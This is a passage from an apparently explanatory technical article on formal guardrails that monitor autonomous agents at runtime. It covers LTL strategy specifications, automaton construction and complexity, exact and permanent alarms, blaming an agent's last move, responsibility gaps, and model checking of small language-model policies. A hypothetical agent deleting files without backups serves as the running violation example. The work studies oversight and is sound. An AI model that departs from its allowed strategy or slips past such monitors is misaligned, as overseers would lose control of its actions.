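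At the outermost level, the agent must ensure that if the service's moves fit α₂, then every delete has a backup in the next round. A single delete is safe because the agent can pause next. The service then either makes the backup or departs from α₂, and a departure satisfies the agent's condition permanently. A second delete in a row is unsafe because the service can then skip the backup without departing from α₂. The construction removes this move, which gives the restriction from the previous section.

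The middle level also excludes traces that satisfy the service's implication only by luck. A trace that begins {d, b}, {d} satisfies the implication because the agent has deleted twice in a row, but the service's backup in round 1 was unsafe, so no strategy in α₂ explains the trace.

### The cost in the worst case

The automaton for an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of 2^(2ⁿ) states for a formula with n different subformulas. G(d → X b) has five subformulas: the whole formula, d → X b, d, X b and b. The bound is therefore 2³², or about 4.3 billion states, and each further subformula squares it. An actual formula's automaton can be far smaller than the bound, as the three-state automaton above shows.

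The number of states remains doubly exponential when assumptions are nested. Removing unsafe moves adds at most one state, and combining automata multiplies their sizes. Over all levels, the number of states is therefore at most that of the largest automaton for a single formula, raised to a power exponential in the nesting depth. This bound is still doubly exponential because the largest single-formula automaton has at most doubly exponentially many states.

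Aminof and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given history violates a specification is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that doubly exponential time is enough and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The lower bound holds even for two agents and the empty history. The empty history is a violation exactly when no allowed strategy exists, and deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as LTL synthesis, the computation of a single enforcing strategy. In worst-case complexity, judging an agent against all allowed strategies is therefore no harder than finding one of them. The complexity stays this low because the method works with traces. Strategy Logic, a language that quantifies directly over strategies, can also express the synthesis problem in simple cases, but according to Aminof and colleagues the resulting algorithm has exponentially higher complexity.

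The manager pays this cost when building the automaton, before the monitor starts to run.

### What synthesis tools can handle

Neither KR paper reports an implementation, but existing synthesis tools perform most of the same steps. These tools take a formula and a division of its atoms between two players, decide whether an enforcing strategy exists, and construct one if it does. The SYNTCOMP competition regularly compares them on shared benchmarks.

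In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) ran four LTL tools on the 1,585 benchmarks of the 2025 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Their own tool decided whether an enforcing strategy exists in 1,412 cases, or 89 percent. The other three solved between 1,319 and 1,361. All four tools solved 924 benchmarks in under ten seconds, and none solved 128. Most of these specifications are therefore either easy for all four tools or too hard for any of them within the time limit.

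SemML is fast partly because it builds only a fraction of the automaton. It alternates between adding states and checking whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game, using a machine-learning model to guide which states it adds next. A guardrail can make only limited use of this shortcut, because a single winning strategy may visit few states, but a monitor must account for every allowed strategy and so needs the safe moves in every state that any of them can reach. The competition results are therefore an optimistic guide to how large a guardrail's specification can be.

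For finite traces, the task is easier in practice. The automaton is an ordinary one with final states, and the agent wins by reaching one of them. Working backwards from the final states solves this game in time proportional to the game's size, so most of the effort goes into building the automaton. This is difficult because of the number of states and the number of possible rounds, which doubles with every atom and exceeds a million at twenty atoms.

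Duret-Lutz and colleagues reduce the second problem with decision diagrams, in which each node tests one atom and different states share nodes. Their tool, ltlfsynt, plays the game on these nodes, so the players set one atom at a time. If the diagram tests the agent's atoms before the service's, some nodes represent a half-finished round in which the agent has moved and the service has not. A guardrail can use these nodes to check moves, because a move is safe exactly when the agent wins from the node it leads to. In their experiments, ltlfsynt decided LTLf specifications faster than seven existing tools.

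*Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs*, by Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues, reports that ltlfsynt won its part of the 2025 competition. They have since extended the approach to LTL formulas on infinite traces that combine safety properties with requirements that something happen at least once. Both G(d → X b) and G(d → b) belong to this class. Its automata need only a simple form of acceptance, in which each group of mutually reachable states is either all accepting or all rejecting.

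Synthesis can also handle goals that the agent cannot fully enforce. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes a tool that enforces as much as possible of a specification with several parts when no strategy can enforce every part. With a limit of 300 seconds, its best-performing method solved 1,060 of 1,145 benchmarks. The tool ran out of time while still building the automata for the individual formulas in only 30 cases.

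A guardrail for arbitrary LTL needs a solver for games with full Emerson-Lei acceptance. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) presents a working prototype, LydiaSyft+, for two logics that extend finite-trace properties to infinite traces. Aminof and colleagues point out that their construction also works for these logics, because it uses only the fact that LTL formulas translate into Emerson-Lei automata.

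## Running the monitor and raising the alarm

The automaton for Cns(α) reads infinite traces, but a monitor has only the rounds completed so far. Aminof and colleagues therefore convert the automaton into one that reads finite histories. They mark each state from which the original automaton would accept no trace. They then drop the acceptance condition, keep the states and transitions, and use the marked states as the final states of an ordinary finite-word automaton, the guardrail automaton. It accepts a history if the history leads to a marked state, so acceptance means an alarm.

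To check a state, the manager searches for a loop reachable from it whose labels, taken together, satisfy the acceptance formula. The automaton accepts some trace from the state exactly when such a loop exists. In the worst case the search takes time exponential in the number of labels, but the manager does it only once, before the run.

With the corrected automaton from the previous section, the search is hardly necessary. If the agent makes an unsafe move, the automaton enters the rejecting state. If the move is safe, the round ends in a state from which the agent can still enforce its property, so the automaton accepts at least one trace from there. The rejecting state is therefore the only marked state that a run can reach, unless the agent cannot enforce its property even at the start. For α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X b)), the only reachable states are "clear" and "alarm". The monitor stays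 in "clear" on the rounds ∅ and {b}, moves to "alarm" on {d} and {d, b}, and never returns to "clear".

### Why the alarm is exact and permanent

The guardrail automaton accepts a full history h exactly when no strategy in α is consistent with h. To prove this, let q be the state that h leads to.

Suppose some strategy σ in α is consistent with h. Let the agent continue to follow σ while the others do anything. The resulting trace begins with h and is consistent with σ, so it belongs to Cns(α) and the automaton for Cns(α) accepts it. The automaton therefore accepts some continuation from q, so q is unmarked.

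Now suppose that q is unmarked. Then the automaton accepts some infinite continuation from q. Attached to h, this continuation gives a trace in Cns(α), which is consistent with some strategy in α. Its beginning h is consistent with the same strategy. ∎

The monitor also raises the alarm as early as possible. Until then, some allowed strategy still fits the history, so an earlier alarm would flag an agent that might be following that strategy.

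De Giacomo and colleagues count a trace as consistent only if the environment follows the rules of the business process. Under this narrower definition, the equivalence can fail. If the environment breaks a rule, for example by omitting the decision on the travel type after a submission, no trace in their set begins with the resulting history. Every agent's monitor then raises an alarm, even if the agent's moves fit an allowed strategy. The remedy is to admit every behaviour of the environment when forming Cns(α), and to use the process rules only to determine which strategies are allowed.

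An alarm is permanent because if no allowed strategy fits a history, none fits any continuation of it. In the automaton, every transition from a marked state leads to a marked state, so a single alarm state can replace them all. After the alarm, the monitor gives no information about the rest of the run. Its output is the same whether an agent deletes a file only in round 2 or in every round from round 2 onwards. A manager who wants to count further violations has to restart the monitor and choose its starting state.

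### One lookup per round

To run the monitor, an organisation needs the transition table and the number of the current state. After each round, the monitor looks up the entry for the current state and the round's outcome, moves to the state given there, and raises an alarm if that state is marked. Each round takes one lookup, however long the run, because the monitor never rereads the history. The same table can also be used to check a recorded log after the run has ended.

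The table for α₁ has eight entries, one for each combination of two states and four possible outcomes. A larger specification makes the table longer but doesn't slow the lookups. The upper bound quoted earlier for a finite-trace formula with five subformulas is 2³² states. An automaton of that size would need only 32 bits to store the current state, but with four outcomes per round its table would have about 17 billion entries.

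### Bad prefixes and three verdicts

The guardrail adapts an older kind of monitor, which checks the formula itself by looking for bad prefixes, the histories that violate the formula however they continue. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, studied bad prefixes to simplify checking system models before deployment. General methods look for an infinite run that violates the property, which means searching for a loop. For a safety property, it is enough to search for a bad prefix, which is simpler and gives the engineer a finite error trace to read.

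For a deterministic automaton, Kupferman and Vardi find the bad prefixes by marking the states from which the automaton accepts nothing, the same step that completes the guardrail. For an LTL formula, an automaton that recognises all the bad prefixes can need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. In a simplified version of their example, a log contains binary codes of n digits, and the code after a certain marker must be new. Once all 2ⁿ codes have occurred, the log becomes a bad prefix as soon as the marker appears, because no new code is left. To detect this, the automaton must track which codes have occurred, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes. The length of the formula that states the rule is only quadratic in n.

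Kupferman and Vardi also distinguish bad prefixes that display the whole violation from those that require some reasoning. One of their examples, rewritten with the atoms of the running example, is

G(¬d ∨ (X b ∧ X ¬b)).

This formula requires the round after every delete both to contain a backup and not to contain one. No trace can satisfy both requirements, so the history up to and including the first delete is already a bad prefix. A procedure that only processes the formula's requirements one round at a time finds the contradiction a round later.

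Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that a monitor should report at the first bad prefix, without waiting for the violation to become visible. Their monitor gives one of three verdicts: "true", "false" or "inconclusive". These correspond to "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "not yet settled", used earlier for finite histories. They first proposed this scheme in 2006 in *Monitoring of real-time properties*.

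They illustrate the need for a third verdict with a C++ program that must not start a thread before it finishes initialising. The formula is ¬spawn U init, which has the same form as ¬d U b. It becomes permanently false if a thread starts too early, or true if initialisation comes first. Before either event, a monitor with only two verdicts would have to give one that the next event might overturn.

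To build the monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate both the formula and its negation into automata and find the states from which each automaton accepts nothing. The verdict is "false" once the formula's automaton can no longer accept, and "true" once the negation's can no longer accept. The worst case is again doubly exponential, but when they built monitors for a standard collection of specification patterns from software engineering, almost all the monitors for its LTL formulas had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

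Their implementation also avoids some of the worst-case computation. It keeps nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, and tracks the set of states that the run could have reached. This postpones the second exponential step to the run, when the implementation only has to handle the sets that occur. The guardrail's construction cannot use this shortcut directly, because it first has to solve a game. A nondeterministic automaton may have to guess what the other agents will do later, and a player who relied on such a guess could lose a game that the agent can win.

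The three-valued scheme is still standard. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends it to LTrL, a temporal logic for concurrent systems. Bollig presents the monitor as a Moore machine, an automaton with an output for each state, and proves that a verdict of "true" or "false" never changes. In his general version, the observer may see only some of the atoms and may use a model of the system to rule out some continuations. Classical monitoring is the special case in which the observer sees everything, the specification is a plain LTL formula, and the system can produce any trace.

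Because of the last assumption, a classical monitor waits as long as some continuation could still satisfy the formula, even if that continuation depends on another agent's help. A guardrail runs in the same way and also takes every continuation into account, except that it checks for bad prefixes of Cns(α) instead of bad prefixes of the formula.

### Both monitors on two histories

In two histories, the agent does nothing in round 1 and deletes a file in round 2. The service makes the backup in round 3 in one history but not in the other. The formula monitor checks G(d → X b) with the three-state automaton from the previous section, and the guardrail checks α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X b)) without an assumption about the service.

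| Round | Events | Formula monitor | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | clear: inconclusive | clear: no alarm |
| 2 | {d} | owed: inconclusive | alarm |
| 3, with backup | {b} | clear: inconclusive | alarm |
| 3, without backup | ∅ | broken: false | alarm |

The guardrail fires in round 2 in both histories. Its output must be the same in both because the histories are identical up to that point. The formula monitor fires in round 3 in the history without the backup and never fires in the history with it.

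The alarm in the history with the backup is correct, even though nothing has gone wrong and the formula can still hold forever, because no strategy in α₁ deletes a file in any run. A manager who considers a delete acceptable when a backup follows has written the wrong specification and should add an assumption about the service.

Without the backup, the formula monitor fires a round after the file is gone, when the agent has done nothing that round and no later move by either side can make the formula true. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe the same problem in physical systems such as vehicles. By the time a monitor recognises an approaching violation, the system may already be in a region from which it cannot meet its specification.

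### Without assumptions, the guardrail is never later

If α = Enforce(φ), with no assumption about the other agents, the guardrail for α fires no later than the formula monitor for φ on any run, as in this example.

For the proof, suppose that the formula monitor fires at a full history h. Then no continuation of h satisfies φ. Every trace in Cns(α) satisfies φ, because some strategy that enforces φ could have produced it. No continuation of h therefore lies in Cns(α). If a strategy in α were consistent with h, the agent could keep following it and produce such a continuation, so no strategy in α is consistent with h. The guardrail fires at h, if it has not fired already. ∎

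The size of the lead depends on how much of the formula the agent controls. For G ¬d there is none: the agent can enforce the formula by itself, and both monitors fire at the first delete. At the other extreme is

G(d → F b),

which requires a backup at some point after or during every round with a delete, but sets no deadline. The formula monitor never reaches a verdict, because any finite history can continue with a backup or without one. The guardrail for Enforce₁(G(d → F b)) fires at the first delete, since the service might never make another backup. Even a formula without a single bad prefix can thus define a set of allowed strategies whose violations show up at once.

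### With assumptions, the alarm may come later or never

Adding an assumption can only enlarge the set of allowed strategies, and a larger set can explain more histories. The alarm therefore comes at the same time as it would without the assumption, later, or not at all.

The proof above also no longer holds, because Cns(α) can now contain traces that violate the formula. An allowed strategy has to achieve the goal only while the other agents keep to the assumption, so if they violate it, the formula may be false even though the agent did everything required.

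The table gives the round in which each monitor first raises an alarm in four histories. "Pausing service" means the nested assumption that the service makes every backup that is due as long as the agent never deletes in consecutive rounds. "Reliable service" means the assumption that the service enforces G(d → X b) whatever the agent does.

| History | Formula monitor | Guardrail, no assumption | Guardrail, pausing service | Guardrail, reliable service |
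|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅, {d}, {b} | none | 2 | none | none |
| ∅, {d}, ∅ | 3 | 2 | none | none |
| ∅, {d}, {d, b} | none | 2 | 3 | none |
| ∅, {d}, {d} | 3 | 2 | 3 | none |

With the pausing service, the agent may delete once but not twice in a row, so the alarm comes in round 3 instead of round 2, or not at all. With the reliable service, every agent strategy is allowed, so the guardrail can never raise an alarm.

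An assumption can delay the guardrail's alarm compared with a guardrail that has none, but it cannot make the guardrail fire after the formula monitor. If the formula monitor fires first, the guardrail never fires at all. To see this, suppose that the formula monitor fires at h while some allowed strategy σ is still consistent with h. If the other agents' moves in h also fitted strategies permitted by the assumption, those strategies together with σ would produce a trace that begins with h. Since σ is allowed, this trace would satisfy the formula, which is impossible after a bad prefix. Some other agent must therefore have departed from the assumption already. No continuation of h can undo that, so the agent owes nothing from then on, and every continuation is consistent with some allowed strategy. ∎

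For example, in the history ∅, {d}, ∅, with the pausing service as the assumption, the missed backup in round 3 ends the agent's obligations. The agent can then delete a file in every later round without triggering its guardrail. In the three-valued scheme, a monitor for Cns(α) would output "true" at this point, meaning that nothing the agent does can count as a violation any more.

A manager who relies on an assumption therefore needs to know when it has failed. One way to find out is to run a second guardrail for the service, built from the same strategy expression that describes the service in the agent's specification. When that guardrail fires in round 3 of this history, the manager learns that the agent's own guardrail no longer restricts anything.

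## Why the shortest violating history points to the agent's last move

When a run sets off the guardrail, the alarm comes at the minimal violating history, which is the run's first full history that no allowed strategy explains. Every shorter full history of the same run has at least one allowed strategy that explains it. Aminof and colleagues argue that the agent's move in the final round of the minimal violating history caused the violation, so the alarm also identifies the move responsible.

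### From the alarm to a single move

Let h be a minimal violating history with at least one round, and let h′ be the same history without its last round.

1. Because h′ is shorter than h, at least one allowed strategy is consistent with it. Let S be the set of all such strategies.
2. Take any strategy σ in S. When the agent's turn came in the last round, σ prescribed a particular move.
3. Had the agent made that move, the history at the end of the round would still have been consistent with σ, whatever the others did. Consistency places conditions only on the agent's own moves.
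4. But h is not consistent with any allowed strategy, so it is not consistent with σ. The agent must have made a different move from the one σ prescribed.
5. This is true of every σ in S. The agent's last move therefore departed from every allowed strategy that still explained its behaviour, and no move by anyone else could have had this effect. ∎

For example, if α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X b)), h could be ∅, {d}. The strategy "never delete" still fit the history after round 1, but the delete in round 2 ruled out that strategy and every other allowed one.

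The proof does not depend on how the manager specified the set, so it also covers best-effort sets. The set must be non-empty, because otherwise the minimal violating history is the empty history, which has no last round and so no move to blame.

The agent may have chosen a forbidden strategy long before its last move. For example, an agent that planned from the start to delete a file in round 2 was already using a forbidden strategy in round 1. But its moves up to then were also consistent with "never delete", and if it had switched to that strategy, the whole run would have satisfied the specification. Deleting the file made this impossible, and in this sense the deletion caused the violation.

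Each agent has its own specification and its own guardrail, so blaming one agent does not reduce the blame on another. For example, if the manager forbids the agent to delete and requires the service to make a backup in every round, the single round {d} sets off both guardrails.

Under central control in the travel-expense process, by contrast, De Giacomo and colleagues compare the history with a set of strategy combinations for all the agents together, and the argument identifies only the last joint move. Suppose that in every allowed combination either the agent or the service acts in round 1, but not both. If both act, one allowed combination fits the delete and another fits the backup, but none fits both. Neither move is wrong by itself, and De Giacomo and colleagues hold the controller responsible.

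### When an assumption fails

In the history ∅, {d}, ∅, the backup due in round 3 never comes. If the agent may assume a reliable service, its guardrail raises no alarm, as before.

Suppose the service's own specification is Enforce₂(G(d → X b)). The first two rounds fit this specification because no backup was due in either. In round 3, every allowed strategy makes a backup but the service makes none, so the service's guardrail fires. By the same argument as before, applied to the service instead of the agent, the cause is the service's last move, which was to do nothing.

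Which side sets off an alarm depends on how the manager specified the two sides. The table shows four ways to specify them for this one history.

| Agent's specification | Service's specification | Alarms in ∅, {d}, ∅ |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce G(d → X b), no assumption | Enforce G(d → X b) | agent in round 2, service in round 3 |
| Enforce G(d → X b), no assumption | no restriction | agent in round 2 |
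| Enforce G(d → X b), assuming a reliable service | Enforce G(d → X b) | service in round 3 |
| Enforce G(d → X b), assuming a reliable service | no restriction | none |

In the last row, the file is gone but nobody has breached a specification. The manager let the agent rely on backups that the service had no duty to make. Researchers call such a case a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a decision procedure as gap-free if every possible outcome has at least one responsible agent.

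The manager can rule out such gaps for any violation that a finite history can show. It is enough that each of the other agents has a specification at least as strict as the agent's assumption about it, so that every strategy it may use also belongs to the assumed set. To prove this, suppose that a history h makes the agent's formula permanently false and no guardrail has fired. Then every agent has an allowed strategy that fits h, and the strategies of the others all satisfy the assumption. Together, these strategies produce a trace that begins with h. This trace must satisfy the formula, because the agent's strategy enforces it under the assumption. That is impossible, so at least one guardrail has fired. ∎

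With nested assumptions, one agent's guardrail can fire even though another agent's omission completed the violation. For the service that needs a pause after each backup, the history ∅, {d}, {d} violates G(d → X b) in round 3 because the service makes no backup. But only the agent's guardrail fires, because the second delete in a row released the service from its obligation before the service moved.

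A similar use of nesting settles an example from *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025). Two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first whether to dump its stock, and factory B decides after seeing what A did. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible for the death of the fish if, when its turn came, it had a strategy that would have saved them whatever the other factory did next. If A dumps, neither factory is responsible. A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because B might have dumped anyway, and B could not save the fish once A had dumped.

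Jiang and Naumov fill this gap with second-order responsibility, or responsibility for nobody being responsible. A has it here because A could have held back, which would have ensured that B was responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each decide once, one after the other, responsibility up to order n leaves no gap.

Guardrails give the same result without higher orders if the manager writes two specifications. B must save the fish if A does not dump, and A must save the fish if B meets its own specification. A's only allowed strategy is then not to dump, so dumping triggers A's guardrail. If A does not dump but B does, only B's guardrail triggers.

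### When the environment breaks its own rules

Step 3 of the proof requires that the others be allowed to do anything. De Giacomo and colleagues use a narrower definition of consistency, under which a breach by the environment sets off every agent's alarm. This definition does not meet the requirement, so using it leads to blaming the wrong moves.

Suppose the traveller files an internal claim, the executive manager approves it, and the environment records a denial in the next round. This breaks the rule that the manager's approval leads to an approved claim. Suppose also that the traveller, the expense handler and the executive manager had all kept to allowed strategies until then. No trace in the restricted set begins with the history that ends in the denial, so this history is minimal violating for all three of them.

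De Giacomo and colleagues state that the agent's last move is the cause of a minimal violation. Here the three agents made their last moves in the round of the denial, when none of them had a decision to make, and the history would have left the set whatever they did. Step 3 is therefore false under the restricted definition, and the conclusion about the last move no longer follows.

The argument holds again when Cns allows every behaviour of the environment, as it does in the KR paper. The manager can still detect the environment's breach by treating the environment as another agent and building a guardrail for it from the process rules. In the example, this guardrail would fire in the round of the denial and point to the environment's own move.

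Such a guardrail needs rules that the environment can enforce, but the published rules of the expense process, read literally, are not enforceable. One rule makes a submission lead to the decision on the travel type in the next round. Another makes every fact persist if no agent acts, and a third permits only one event at a time. If all the agents do nothing in round 1, no environment can follow all three rules. The restricted set of traces is then empty, and every agent's monitor fires before the run begins. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the rules are consistent, so they presumably intend the persistence rule to make an exception for steps that follow automatically.

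### Breach, harm and knowledge

A guardrail establishes responsibility for breaching a specification, not necessarily for causing harm. Without an assumption about the service, the history ∅, {d}, {b} sets off the agent's guardrail even though the backup arrives on time. Conversely, in the last row of the table above, a file disappears without any alarm.

The alarm is not evidence of intent either, because a deliberate deletion and one caused by a misread file name produce the same history. The agent may not know its specification, since the manager writes it separately from the task. If the specification and the task do not match, an agent that follows its instructions exactly can set off an alarm.

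### Active and passive responsibility

Other researchers start from an outcome and ask whether an agent's choice of strategy brought it about. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, do this for finite traces, with one agent that moves first in each round and an environment that replies. The environment may use any strategy that enforces a given specification E. They call their subject causal responsibility and treat it as necessary for legal and moral responsibility. For an outcome φ, they distinguish three forms:

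- The agent has active responsibility for φ if its strategy leads to φ against every permitted environment strategy, and some other combination of an agent strategy and a permitted environment strategy would have avoided φ.
- The agent anticipates weak passive responsibility for φ if there is a permitted environment strategy against which its own strategy leads to φ, while another agent strategy would have avoided φ.
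- The agent anticipates strong passive responsibility for φ if, in addition, that other strategy dominates its own for the purpose of avoiding φ.

Active responsibility means making something happen, and passive responsibility means letting it happen. An agent that waters a plant every morning is actively responsible for the plant getting water when rain is uncertain. If rain is certain, the agent is not actively responsible, because the plant would have got water anyway.

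We anticipate responsibility when the agent chooses a strategy, and attribute it after a history in which φ occurred. For attribution, we consider only the environment strategies that fit this history. An earlier version of the paper, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024), calls the strong form "inexcusable". Not knowing what the environment would do does not excuse the agent, because the alternative was at least as good against every permitted environment strategy.

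An agent anticipates strong passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for avoiding the outcome. It can always avoid this responsibility, because a best-effort strategy always exists. To avoid weak passive responsibility, it needs a strategy that dominates all others, and according to De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, such strategies rarely exist.

Before a run, these notions closely match the guardrail's. Suppose the agent can enforce its goal, and let the outcome be the failure of that goal. Then the enforcing strategies are exactly the best-effort ones, and exactly those that dominate all others. The agent therefore anticipates passive responsibility for the failure, in both the weak and the strong form, exactly when its strategy is outside the allowed set. If the goal can fail at all, the agent has active responsibility for achieving it exactly when its strategy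 is in the set.

After a run, the guardrail's verdict can differ from the verdict of passive responsibility, which depends on what the service did after the agent's move. The history ∅, {d}, {b} is again an example, with no assumption about the service and with a delete in round 2 without a backup in round 3 as the outcome. The guardrail fires in round 2, but the service makes the backup in round 3, so the outcome does not occur and the agent has no passive responsibility for it. If the service had stayed idle in round 3, the guardrail would still have fired in round 2, but the agent would have had both weak and strong passive responsibility, because "never delete" avoids the outcome against every service strategy.

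The two approaches also treat missing information differently. A guardrail has no access to the agent's strategy and resolves doubt in the agent's favour, raising no alarm if at least one allowed strategy fits the history. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues take the agent's strategy as given, which limits the use of their method for agents that nobody can inspect. They do not know the environment's strategy, because a history shows only how the environment responded to the moves the agent made. They resolve this doubt against the agent, attributing responsibility if at least one environment strategy that fits the history would have let the agent avoid the outcome.

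The test for strong responsibility after a run does not match the definition. According to Theorem 6, the agent has strong passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort against the environment strategies that fit the history. But the agent's strategy always fails against those environment strategies, because it reproduces the history in which the outcome occurred. Any alternative that succeeds against even one of them strictly dominates it, so the test cannot distinguish strong responsibility from weak. The definition avoids this problem by comparing the agent's strategies against all permitted environment strategies.

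The definition and the theorem give different results for the paper's example, in which a plant should get water exactly once. Never watering it is a best-effort strategy, since rain may water it. If the day stays dry, the agent has only weak passive responsibility under the definition, but under the theorem it also has strong responsibility.

### Bad moves in games

Game theory has a notion closer to the guardrail's, that of a bad move. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) studies two-player games with a version of LTL that has five truth values. For "always p", the values from highest to lowest mean that p holds in every round, in every round from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. One player tries to maximize the value and the other to minimize it. A player makes a bad move if they could enforce some value before the move but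 not after it.

In one of their examples, the minimising player has two options. One is a bad move because it lets the opponent ensure that p is true from some round onwards, whereas after the other the opponent can at best ensure that p is true infinitely often. Each bad move raises the value that the opponent can enforce, so with five values the minimising player can make at most four bad moves against an opponent who makes none. Nayak and colleagues use this to build systems that detect such mistakes during a run and exploit them.

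When the only values are true and false, an agent that can still enforce its property makes a bad move exactly when its move is unsafe. If the agent can enforce its property at the start and the manager assumes nothing about the others, the guardrail fires at the end of the round in which the agent makes its first bad move. It fires even in the lucky gamble, where the service happens to make the backup in the same round.

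In the history ∅, {d}, {b}, {d}, the agent makes bad moves in rounds 2 and 4. The backup in round 3 returns it to a position from which it can enforce G(d → X b), and the delete in round 4 loses that position. The guardrail's alarm stays on permanently after round 2 and so doesn't register the second bad move separately. A manager who wants to count breaches could count bad moves instead.

The service's backup in round 3 is also a bad move in this sense. In the game, the service is the opponent, whose objective is to make the formula fail, and it could have done so permanently by staying idle. A bad move is thus a mistake relative to the objective the game assigns the player, and it can be what the manager wanted that player to do.

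### The case against blaming the last move

The last move may be only a small part of what led to the violation. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) gives the example of one prison guard who loads a gun and another who shoots an inmate with it. If only the shooting breaches a specification, a guardrail identifies the second guard but not the first.

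Karimian and colleagues build on a method that traces the whole causal chain. It starts with the direct cause, the action that made the effect true without any later action undoing it. It then adds the earlier actions that made the direct cause possible or gave it its effect, and repeats this step for each action it adds.

When applied to a guardrail, this method can trace a violation back to moves that the manager allowed. Suppose the agent's specification is Enforce₁(G(d → X ¬d)), which lets it delete, but not in consecutive rounds. In the history {d}, {d}, the guardrail raises an alarm in round 2. The delete in round 1 was allowed, but without it the delete in round 2 would have been allowed too. The method therefore includes both deletes in the causal chain, while the guardrail identifies only the second.

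*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for a failing run among its states. For each group of states, it checks whether the system could have avoided the failure by choosing differently in those states while repeating its choices in the other states on the run. A state's responsibility is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much the state adds to all the groups it could join. In one example, the failure is already unavoidable in the last state before it, but a different choice in an earlier state could have led the system into a harmless loop.

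The values can be coarser than this suggests. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) reports that every actor receives either zero or the same constant share in the variant that assumes the states off the failing run would have cooperated.

The answer to this objection follows from step 3. At its last move, the agent could have stayed within its specification whatever the others did in that round. Earlier allowed moves may have made this option less attractive, but they cannot have removed it, so they did not make the breach unavoidable. A dead end like the one in Baier and colleagues' example cannot occur just before a guardrail's first alarm. If the manager regards an earlier move as the real mistake, a stricter specification can forbid it, and the alarm will then come at that move.

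This reply assumes that the agent can make every move the model gives it. Suppose the agent has to check the archive in the round after each delete, and the manager models the check as an atom c under the agent's control, with the specification Enforce₁(G(d → X c)). The agent deletes a file, but the connection to the archive fails, so no check takes place. The guardrail attributes the missing check to the agent, which could not carry it out, and does not flag the decision to delete while the connection was unreliable. If the manager instead assigns c to the environment and makes no assumption about it, the agent can no longer guarantee the check, and the guardrail raises the alarm at the delete.

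## How this differs from model checking before deployment

A guardrail raises its alarm only after the agent has made the offending move. An organisation would prefer to know before deployment that no such move can do harm, and the standard tool for this is a model checker, which determines whether every execution of a system model has a given property. As Bauer and colleagues describe the contrast, a model checker determines whether one set of traces lies inside another, while a monitor determines whether a single trace belongs to a set, which is far easier in most logics.

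For autonomous agents, such a check could cover either of two sets of traces. The first contains the traces that a particular agent can produce with its actual strategy, which machine-learning researchers call its policy. The second contains the traces that can arise when all agents follow their specifications, whatever their policies.

### Checking one agent's policy

To check a policy, the engineer must be able to query it and have a model of its environment. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this for small language models. Their environments are Markov decision processes, finite models in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Their tool describes the current state in a prompt, reads an action from the reply, adds the states this action can lead to, and continues until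 no new states appear. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability that something bad happens, across all the paths the policy could follow.

In one test, the agent had to cross a slippery grid of sixteen cells without falling into a hole. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had probability 0 of falling in, but it also never reached the goal, because its policy reached only four states and any path from the start to the goal needs at least seven.

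These models have at most seven billion parameters, and their scores are no guide to current systems. The method's limits matter more here. Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply, and they require a memoryless policy, one that depends only on the present state. Even with these restrictions, one model took more than four hours for 17 states. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the same state-by-state procedure.

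An agent that responds to the whole past is much harder to check exhaustively. In the running example, the backup service has two options in every round, so a deterministic agent can face 2ⁿ⁻¹ histories before round n. Checking ten rounds takes 1,023 queries, and checking twenty takes more than a million. The result also applies only to the version that the engineer queried, so every update requires a new check.

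### Checking the allowed sets

Aminof and colleagues define a check that needs no access to any agent. The manager supplies a global property φ and a specification αᵥ for each agent v. The check determines whether φ holds whichever strategies the agents choose from those their specifications allow.

The automata for Cns reduce this to a search. By the same argument as for assumptions, the traces that can arise are those in the intersection of all the Cns sets, so φ is guaranteed exactly when

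Cns(α₁) ∩ … ∩ Cns(α_N) ∩ ¬φ = ∅.

To test this, the manager runs the automata for all the Cns sets side by side with the automaton for ¬φ and looks for a reachable loop that satisfies all their acceptance formulas. The check succeeds if there is no such loop. Otherwise, the path to the loop and the loop itself form a counterexample.

Suppose a delete during a backup could corrupt the archive. The manager wants

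φ = G ¬(d ∧ b),

but has written specifications that don't mention this:

α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X ¬d))

α₂ = Enforce₂(G(d → X b)).

The agent may not delete in consecutive rounds, and the service must follow every delete with a backup. The check fails with the counterexample {d, b}, {b}, ∅, ∅, …, because nothing stops the service from making an extra backup in round 1. The manager can then tighten the service's specification so that it makes a backup exactly in the rounds that follow a delete:

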